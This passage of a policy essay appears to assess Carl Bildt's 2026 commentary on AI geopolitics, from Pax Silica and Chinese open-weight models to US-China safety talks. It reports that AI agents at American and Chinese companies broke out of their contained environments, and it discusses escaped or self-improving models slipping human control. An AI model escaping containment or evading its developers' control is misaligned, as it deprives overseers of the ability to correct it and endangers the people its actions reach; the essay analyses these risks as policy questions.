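A downloaded model protects its user against an order like the one on Fable, because nobody can take it back. But this protection covers only the version already downloaded, and Chinese companies could stop publishing new ones, by choice or because Beijing told them to. Running a large model also takes many advanced chips, most of them American designs. A customer who uses a Chinese model through the developer's own servers depends on China instead of the United States.

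In *The US is about to make its allies pick a side*, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in August that cheap Chinese open-weight models were steadily taking market share from closed American ones. This fits Bildt's forecast, but low prices could explain the shift even without the Fable order.

Bildt put the 2026 investment of the five leading American companies at between $500 billion and $600 billion, and said the money was for producing new models. His figure is, if anything, too low, since by February the plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft alone came to roughly $650 billion. But most of that money goes into data centres, which also serve existing customers and run ordinary cloud services. Developing one leading model costs far less, and a European competitor would have to raise that smaller sum first.

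Bildt also thought that the Americans were concentrating on staying at the frontier, while the Chinese were concentrating on spreading AI through their economy and society, and were now doing so faster than the Americans. He had taken part in war games in which China was first to build artificial general intelligence, which he equated with superintelligence. He doubted some of the frightening scenarios, but thought that fear of China getting there first drove much of the American effort to control the frontier. Many Americans had turned against data centres, which they blamed for higher electricity prices and lost jobs, while he saw more enthusiasm in China.

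He gave no figures for how widely either country uses AI. The comparison he had cited in 2020 already put China ahead in adoption, but it predated the current generation of chatbots. The contrast is also one of degree, since Chinese developers could hardly have stayed within months of the Americans without working hard at the frontier too.

### The size of the American lead

In July Bildt thought the American lead was shrinking, but on 22 November he reported talk of a lead of six to nine months in *Om AI och cybersäkerhet, mötet i Shenzhen, nervositet och spänning i närområdet* (2026). He had just come from a RAND board meeting in California that included hours of briefings on AI, but did not say who had made the estimate.

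In January 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap varying from four to fourteen months. Bildt's November range is around that average, and his "few months" in July is nearer the bottom of Epoch's range. The estimate predates both posts, so it cannot show whether the gap narrowed and then widened again. Bildt's figures may differ only because he had talked to different people.

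Epoch compares models that developers have released. Bildt noted that RAND can test more powerful ones, so the American lead inside the laboratories could be longer than the lead among released models, unless Chinese companies are holding back just as much.

A seven-month lag matters more for some uses than for others. A company that wants to translate contracts or answer customers can manage with last winter's model, particularly if it is cheaper. A bank defending its systems is worse off, because an attacker with the newest model may find holes that the bank's older one misses. Losing Mythos may therefore have been more serious for Europe than losing Fable, although far fewer people used Mythos.

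### Robots

Bildt's weakest figure is his July claim that China was making about a million humanoid robots a year. The research firm Omdia counted about 13,000 shipped worldwide in 2025, most of them by Chinese companies. Output has been growing fast, but not nearly by the factor of 75 or more that his figure would require. He may have confused humanoids with industrial robots, such as the arms that weld cars. China made more than half a million industrial robots in 2024.

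A month later, Bildt (2026) wrote in *Om nya AI-risker, om en värld av AI och robotar* that China was building and installing as many robots as the rest of the world combined. This is correct for installations of industrial robots, of which China accounted for 54 per cent in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. He was also right that Elon Musk and other Americans are spending heavily to catch up with China in humanoids, but he was far off on how many humanoids there are.

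By then the United States had banned imports of Chinese robots. Bildt observed that the ban apparently covered small robot vacuum cleaners, which he found hard to see as a security threat. He took it as another sign of how far fear of China was driving American policy.

### Europe, behind in models and home to ASML

Bildt wrote in July that Europe was clearly behind. In his view, the European Commission's AI initiatives had produced little apart from regulation. France's Mistral, Europe's leading developer of AI models, was impressive but not at the frontier, and it needed a lot of capital. He thought Europe was also behind in space and would have nothing to compete with SpaceX's launches for at least a decade.

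Yet the whole industry depends on a European company, ASML in the Netherlands, which is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Bildt doubted that anything in Europe had greater strategic importance for the future. He wrote that ASML built some sixty of these machines a year, each from about 100,000 parts, with around 5,000 suppliers. The figures for parts and suppliers match ASML's own descriptions. Sixty is above its recent sales of 44 in 2024 and 48 in 2025, though it may be about right for 2026 given the demand for AI chips.

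ASML gives Europe less power than its monopoly suggests. The light source in its machines comes from a subsidiary in San Diego, so Washington has a say over where they go, and the Dutch government has never let the company sell its most advanced machines to China. Threatening to withhold them from American customers would also hurt ASML and the Asian factories that make chips for Europe. The threat is more useful as a deterrent, because an American administration that wanted to cut Europe off completely would have to consider its own supply of chips.

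In 2025 ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral and became its largest shareholder. Bildt presented ASML as a strength and Mistral as short of capital, but didn't mention the investment.

### What independence would cost

The 2025 EuroStack report, led by the economist Francesca Bria, went further than Bildt in response to Europe's dependence. It proposed that Europe build its own supply at every level, from chips and cloud services to AI models, and estimated the investment at about €300 billion over ten years. Chamber of Progress, a lobby group funded by large American technology companies, countered that the cost would be around €5 trillion.

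The two estimates are so far apart partly because they cover different things. Bria and her colleagues wanted public and private money to start European alternatives, whereas the lobby group estimated the cost of something closer to replacing what Europe now buys from America. The lobby group's backers would lose business if Europe went ahead, so its estimate deserves suspicion. But €300 billion over a decade is €30 billion a year, about a twentieth of what four American companies planned to invest in 2026. That could pay for a serious European industry, but hardly for one that keeps up with the frontier.

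Ginis, Algaba and Verbeken, three professors at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, reached a similar view just after the order. They accepted that a single instruction from Washington could cut Europe off, but told readers to forget about a European Mythos for now because nobody could catch up overnight. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey instead argued for a multinational AI partnership to spread the cost.

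The Commission is planning up to seven "AI gigafactories", very large data centres for training and running models. It expects to choose the consortia behind them in early 2027, according to EconoTimes' *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica* (2026). These centres could run Mistral's models or downloaded Chinese ones, and an American order against a model would not apply to them, though they would still need American-designed chips. This would be adequate insurance for most users and cost far less than full independence, but it would not replace a tool like Mythos.

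Bildt offers no remedy of his own in his July post. His view that building European models is easier said than done is close to that of the Brussels professors. But he thinks Europe cannot rely on American models and doubts that it can soon build its own, so he should have said which dependence to accept in the meantime.

### Against a trade war with China

Bildt worried that Europe would react to falling behind by closing its market. Before the EU summit in June, people in Brussels talked about a "China shock 2.0" and called for measures against Chinese "overcapacity". He found that word unclear, since a country that makes more of a product than it needs is an exporter. He wrote that the EU's deficit with China had reached a billion euros a day, but that Germany and Sweden ran relatively larger surpluses in their total trade and had no interest in condemning surpluses.

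He did accept that some Chinese industries received subsidies that broke world trade rules, and that Europe ought to have instruments to counter them. He also accepted that Chinese companies had gained a technological lead in other fields, but argued that tariffs would not help there. Making Chinese cars more expensive in Europe, he wrote, does not make European cars better on world markets.

In October, in *Om EU-perspektiv från Bryssel, ICG-perspektiv från Haag och lite annat*, Bildt (2026) also warned of retaliation. He wrote that Trump had started his trade war with great fanfare and backed down fairly quickly when China hit back, and that China would also retaliate against the EU unless Brussels could justify its measures clearly and strictly. He argued that tariffs protect what already exists but rarely create anything new.

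The warning about retaliation is well founded. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that carmakers and arms manufacturers need, and European factories suffered along with American ones. The claim about creating the new is weaker. China kept a 25 per cent tariff on imported cars until 2018, while it built up the industry that Europeans now fear. Subsidies, a huge home market and fierce domestic competition also helped that industry grow, but the tariff did not prevent it from doing so.

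In 2025 the economists Sander Tordoir and Brad Setser urged Germany to back stronger European trade defences against subsidised Chinese competition. Supporters of tariffs also argue that the long-term reforms Bildt prefers, such as deeper capital markets and better research, take years to work, and that factories that close in the meantime seldom reopen. If Europe loses its makers of batteries, cars and robots, it will depend on China for these products much as it now depends on America for AI. Bildt treats Europe's dependence on American AI as a brutal warning but says much less about the risk of depending on Chinese manufacturing.

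The two sides are closer on some measures than their language suggests. In 2024 the EU put extra duties of up to 35.3 per cent on Chinese electric cars after investigating the subsidies behind them. These duties fit Bildt's condition that measures must have a clear justification. He objects to broader measures aimed at Chinese exports as such, where the harm from retaliation is easier to see than the benefit. He held to this in December, writing in *Om dialoger i Doha, allt mer oro kring AI och säkerhet* (Bildt 2026) that Trump's tariffs were weighing on the world economy while AI investment drove it forward.

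### Pax Silica and the rival blocs

While Bildt was arguing against a break with China, Washington was organising its partners into Pax Silica, a group it launched in 2025 to secure the supply of AI models, semiconductors and the minerals needed to make them. Members get access to shared investment opportunities. They include Japan, South Korea, Australia, Britain, Sweden and Finland, and the group grew quickly in the summer of 2026.

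The EU joined Pax Silica on 23 June, while Europeans were still locked out of Fable. A senior official travelled to the United States to sign with a mandate from the member states, according to Adnkronos' *EU, 'Pax Silica signed, senior official at summit today'* (2026). In *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), the European Commission presented signing as a way to strengthen supply chains and improve coordination among allies.

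French critics called the initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to Tao (2026), in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*. Tao writes for Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper that often emphasizes Western divisions, but was relaying a Euronews report. Tao's article also noted that the declaration was not legally binding. That week, 35 countries also signed a separate declaration on AI, promising to put policies for growth ahead of strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

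China answered in July with its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). In August Reuters obtained a draft letter from the US State Department telling the 35 signatories that they could not belong to both camps. According to Stanciuc, the draft read, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." Only Kazakhstan, a source of critical minerals, was then in both groups. *USA skickar brev till Sverige* (Stenlund, 2026) reported that Sweden was due to receive the letter. It is unclear whether the State Department ever sent it.

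Europe has not yet faced a real choice, because the EU had received no formal invitation to WAICO by 23 October, EconoTimes reported. American pressure has still continued. In November the United States wanted to turn Pax Silica into a wider economic security pact, and asked members to endorse it in San Francisco on the 15th. EU countries objected to vague definitions and to wording about superintelligence, and feared losing their freedom to make their own rules, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026).

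The internet has not splintered in the way Bildt's commission feared in 2016. The network still works across the divide, and an engineer in Stockholm can use both American and Chinese models. The economist Alicia García-Herrero (2026), in *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI*, argued that governments can restrict hardware but that software crosses borders too easily for a complete split. The Fable order showed that closed models can be an exception. Washington cut off access to one in a single evening, because one company controlled that access. Open-weight models are much harder to contain, and most of the best ones are Chinese. Repeated restrictions on closed American models therefore give other countries more reason to use open-weight models, which Washington cannot restrict.

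A membership rule like the one in the draft letter would have the opposite effect, penalizing countries for cooperating with China even where the technology crosses borders freely. That would lead to the bloc-building that Sahin and Barker warned about in 2021. It would also be difficult for Bildt, who wants Europe close to America but not in an economic conflict with China. He did not mention Pax Silica in the July, August and October to December posts discussed here, but he writes every week and may have discussed it elsewhere.

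## From the race with China to talks with China on AI safety, July–December 2026

In July 2026 Bildt wrote about AI mainly as a race between the United States and China. In August he called for the two countries to hold talks on AI safety, and in the autumn he reported growing alarm about the technology itself, regardless of who was ahead. He still worried about the race, but it took up less of his writing.

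### The fear of China getting there first

In his July post, Bildt wrote that staying ahead of China was "absolutely decisive" (translated from the Swedish) and that the Americans were managing it. He had just described how the question of keeping a lead over China dominated the American debate on national security, and he did not make clear whether the statement was part of that summary or his own judgement. He was probably reporting an American view that he partly shared, since he had warned in 2018 that the West must not lose the digital race.

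Bildt was more guarded about the war games in which China reached artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. He did not say which parts of the frightening scenarios he doubted, or who had organised the games. One can safely conclude only that he took the possibility seriously but thought parts of the scenarios were exaggerated.

He also equated AGI with superintelligence, which most researchers treat as separate ideas. AGI usually means a system that can do roughly any mental work a human can, while a superintelligence would far outperform the best humans. The difference matters for the war games. A country that reached AGI first would gain a huge supply of cheap skilled labour, but a rival a few months behind would soon have the same. A country with a superintelligence might be able to disable its rival's defences before the rival caught up. So the frightening scenarios depend on how quickly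 AGI leads to superintelligence, a step Bildt's definition leaves out. That step could be very fast if AI systems take over the work of improving AI.

### The call for talks

In the weeks after that post, several AI agents at American and Chinese companies reportedly broke out of the closed environments meant to contain them. On 9 August Bildt wrote that the companies had dealt with these cases, but he asked what would happen if a company failed to, and whether anyone could regain control of a model that had been improving itself in ways its developers could hardly see. He thought such questions had almost no answer, and found that slightly frightening in itself.

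He then wrote that he was among those who considered a global dialogue on AI safety one of the most important issues of the moment. He said that above all the United States and China had to start talking seriously, and that Europe obviously had to have a role as well. Unlike in July, he was plainly giving his own view.

The July post described the danger that China might have the best model, to which the natural response is to move faster. The August post described the danger that somebody in either country might build a model they could not control. Being ahead doesn't protect against that, since the leader is the most likely to build such a model first. Bildt never said how he would weigh the two dangers when they require opposite policies.

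Bildt was right about the timing of the talks. He wrote that informal talks had already taken place and that more formal ones were planned for September, probably just before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York, where they focused on trade and AI, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026).

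### What the September summit produced

Trump received Xi at the White House on 24 September. In a fact sheet issued late the following evening, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents. It also said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Chinese state media kept using "artificial intelligence". The new name repeats Bildt's confusion in official language, because it covers everything from a translation tool to a machine that could outwit its makers.

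The channel could be useful in a crisis. If a model escaped from a Chinese laboratory and began attacking American banks, officials in Washington would see an attack from China and have little time to decide whether Beijing had ordered it. A prompt warning from Beijing could stop them from retaliating against the wrong target. But they would have to believe it, and a government that had launched a deliberate attack could make the same claim.

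The White House did not say what would count as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Nearly two months later, the two governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). These details matter because a hotline works only if someone answers, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon.

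The announced measures did not limit what companies may build, and the summit left the two countries' competition over technology unresolved, according to the introduction to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). Trump had not wanted limits. A few hours before the meeting, he posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that the Justice Department was guardrail enough. China's foreign ministry gave a warmer account, saying Trump told Xi in the meeting that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should cooperate more on it. Stan (2026) noted in *'Always under human control'* that the White House had not published its own account by the next morning. Trump's post is the better guide to his policy, because he also told the United Nations that week that America would reject any global mechanism to control AI.

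### What Shenzhen added

The two presidents held their third meeting of the year on 19 November, speaking for about an hour at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Ng (2026) described in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* how warmly they treated each other while the dispute over chip controls went on. Bessent had raised expectations before the meeting by saying that the new dialogue would let the two sides share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

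Afterwards Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that the technology should not act on its own in "major military actions". Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes both statements. The first is broader because it would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the second might cover only the decision to start a large attack, which no government is likely to hand to a machine.

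The new understanding extends one from 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither government has explained how the new understanding will work, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The Chinese account is even vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping the technology under human control. Xinhua did not report any agreement on military AI or mention the incident channel or the testing of models.

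Trump also repeated his opposition to global rules that could constrain AI at the summit, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Bildt had demanded in August that the two powers start talking, and by that standard this was real progress. The Biden administration had held only one formal round of AI talks with China, in Geneva in 2024. Now AI was on the agenda whenever the presidents met. But nothing the two governments have announced would have prevented the summer's escapes or helped anyone regain control of a model.

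### What he heard at RAND

While Trump was in Shenzhen, Bildt was in Santa Monica for a meeting of RAND's board. In his post of 22 November, he wrote that the race with China had often dominated the board's earlier discussions of AI. People there still worried that China would catch up, but this time they worried more about the development of AI itself. Experts told him that work on safety was falling behind the models, and that this could cause serious trouble later. They also talked about astonishing opportunities in mathematics, medicine and biotechnology.

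Bildt himself concluded that AI now finds holes in computer systems much faster than people can close them. He called this a structural vulnerability, which hostile states could also exploit, and said governments should take it seriously.

Bildt's account is good evidence that the mood had changed among people close to the American government, but weaker evidence that the danger had grown. The board met during a series of outages at large American organisations, which had made many people nervous. Bildt accepted the official assurance that the outages were unconnected, but they may well have influenced the discussion.

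In the same post, he wrote that Trump had rushed over to greet Vladimir Putin as a friend in Shenzhen, and he judged Putin the winner because the meeting made Russia look like the equal of America and China. He wrote nothing about AI in connection with the summit, even though he had called talks on AI safety one of the most important issues of the moment in August and Bessent had announced the military understanding two days before.

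### The MI6 chief in Doha

Two weeks later Bildt was at the Doha Forum, an annual conference in Qatar, where Blaise Metreweli, who heads Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, spoke on 5 December. She warned of "potentially catastrophic risks" from AI and a coming period of broad cyber disruption, according to AsiaOne's *British spy chief warns of AI's 'catastrophic risks' and cyber disruption ahead* (2026). In his post the next day, Bildt wrote that she had said in public much of what he had heard less formally at RAND. He added that the recent cyber incidents were only the beginning unless somebody brought the development of AI under control.

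He also singled out a risk made public only that week: the newest models might break advanced encryption. AFP's *Could AI escape human control?* listed encryption among the things Metreweli said AI could threaten. On the day of her speech, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms, saw no immediate threat to the public, and said the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers were not affected.

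In 2015 Bildt told Europeans that encryption would protect their data wherever they stored it, which is less reassuring if machines can find flaws in it. But in 2025 he and Anja Manuel urged Europe and America to agree on encryption that could resist quantum computers. That advice looks better now, because switching to such encryption would also protect against the weaknesses the two companies found.

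Encryption also shows how hard it would be for Washington and Beijing to be open with each other. Both governments have a reason to report a flaw, because companies in both countries need secure connections, but their spies want to read each other's messages and so have a reason to keep it quiet. The two companies told the US government before they told the public.

Bildt wrote that Metreweli had made clear that the dangers also called for talks and agreements with China. He thought her message was probably meant not least for the United States, where critics of China had gained ground after the Nvidia affair. That is a reasonable guess, since the most powerful models are American, but she may have been describing what Britain wanted for itself. She called for cooperation with Beijing on hotlines for AI crises and urged companies to allow independent safety tests before they release models,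 according to Europeans TODAY's *Why MI6's chief wants to talk to China about AI risks* (2026). She announced no agreement. Bildt mentioned neither the hotlines nor the tests, though both are more concrete than anything in his own call for talks.

### The objection, and a thin reply

In August Bildt said he had met people in the United States who criticised every step toward such talks because they saw the talks as a Chinese attempt to slow America down. He did not name them, but several people have published related arguments.

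Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote in September that America was committed to dialogue but would not let it drift toward global governance, as Stan reported. He worried that talks that begin with exchanging information can end with limits on American companies, though he did not accuse China of plotting this. Bessent argues that America's lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he says attackers are already using. On that view, slowing down would make America less safe. Yet Bessent negotiated the incident channel himself, so he evidently thinks a country can race and talk at the same time.

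In *AI är det nya geopolitiska vapnet* ("AI is the new geopolitical weapon"), a Swedish article of 21 September, the journalist and China specialist Jojje Olsson warned that the West could end up slowing AI development alone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called for slower development. Amodei accepted that slowing down would be a serious security risk if it let China take the lead, so he wanted an agreement with Beijing on testing models before release and on how fast AI may improve itself. Olsson thought such an agreement highly unlikely, because China's foreign ministry had dismissed the warnings about AI as scaremongering.

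Olsson's evidence counts against the objection as Bildt heard it. If Beijing wanted to frighten Americans into slowing down, it would be unlikely to tell them that the frightening stories were false. But China would gain just as much if the Americans slowed down on their own.

Verification is the harder problem. During the Cold War each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite, but satellites cannot show what an AI model can do. Inspectors could count the chips in data centres, yet Washington cannot even keep track of all the chips American companies sell. Employees, the press or the courts would also be more likely to expose an American company that broke an agreement than a secret Chinese laboratory that did the same, so a treaty might in practice bind only the United States.

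Supporters of talks reply that an AI catastrophe would not be confined to one country. *Trump and Xi should rethink how to run the AI race* (2026), an Atlantic Council column published before the September summit, urged the two leaders to put the threat from the most advanced AI at the top of their agenda. Analysts interviewed for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) said that terrorists using AI could endanger both countries, but they did not expect substantial cooperation soon. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe, but that it is very difficult for them to act aggressively together because they see AI as a means of competing. The analysts thought modest steps were more likely and might lead to closer diplomacy later.

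Bildt replied that an almost panicky fear of China taking the lead was driving the critics. He hoped the summer's incidents would make more people see how serious the situation was. He may be right about the critics' motives, but their argument about verification could still be sound, and he did not answer it.

Bildt could have answered this objection by first proposing that the two governments warn each other about escaped models and compare methods for testing models. Neither measure slows anyone down or requires much trust. The objection is strong only against limits on development, where one side could gain a lot by cheating, and he could have left those for later. Instead he called for a dialogue without saying what the two governments should agree on or how either could check that the other was keeping its word.

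He was just as vague about Europe. He wrote in August that Europeans were far behind in both the technology and the discussion of its consequences, so it is not obvious why Washington or Beijing would want them in their talks. But the EU could contribute the definition of a "serious incident" in its AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful models to report such incidents to Brussels. The United States and China would have to adapt the definition because they are military rivals, but it would give them a starting point for deciding when to use their new channel.
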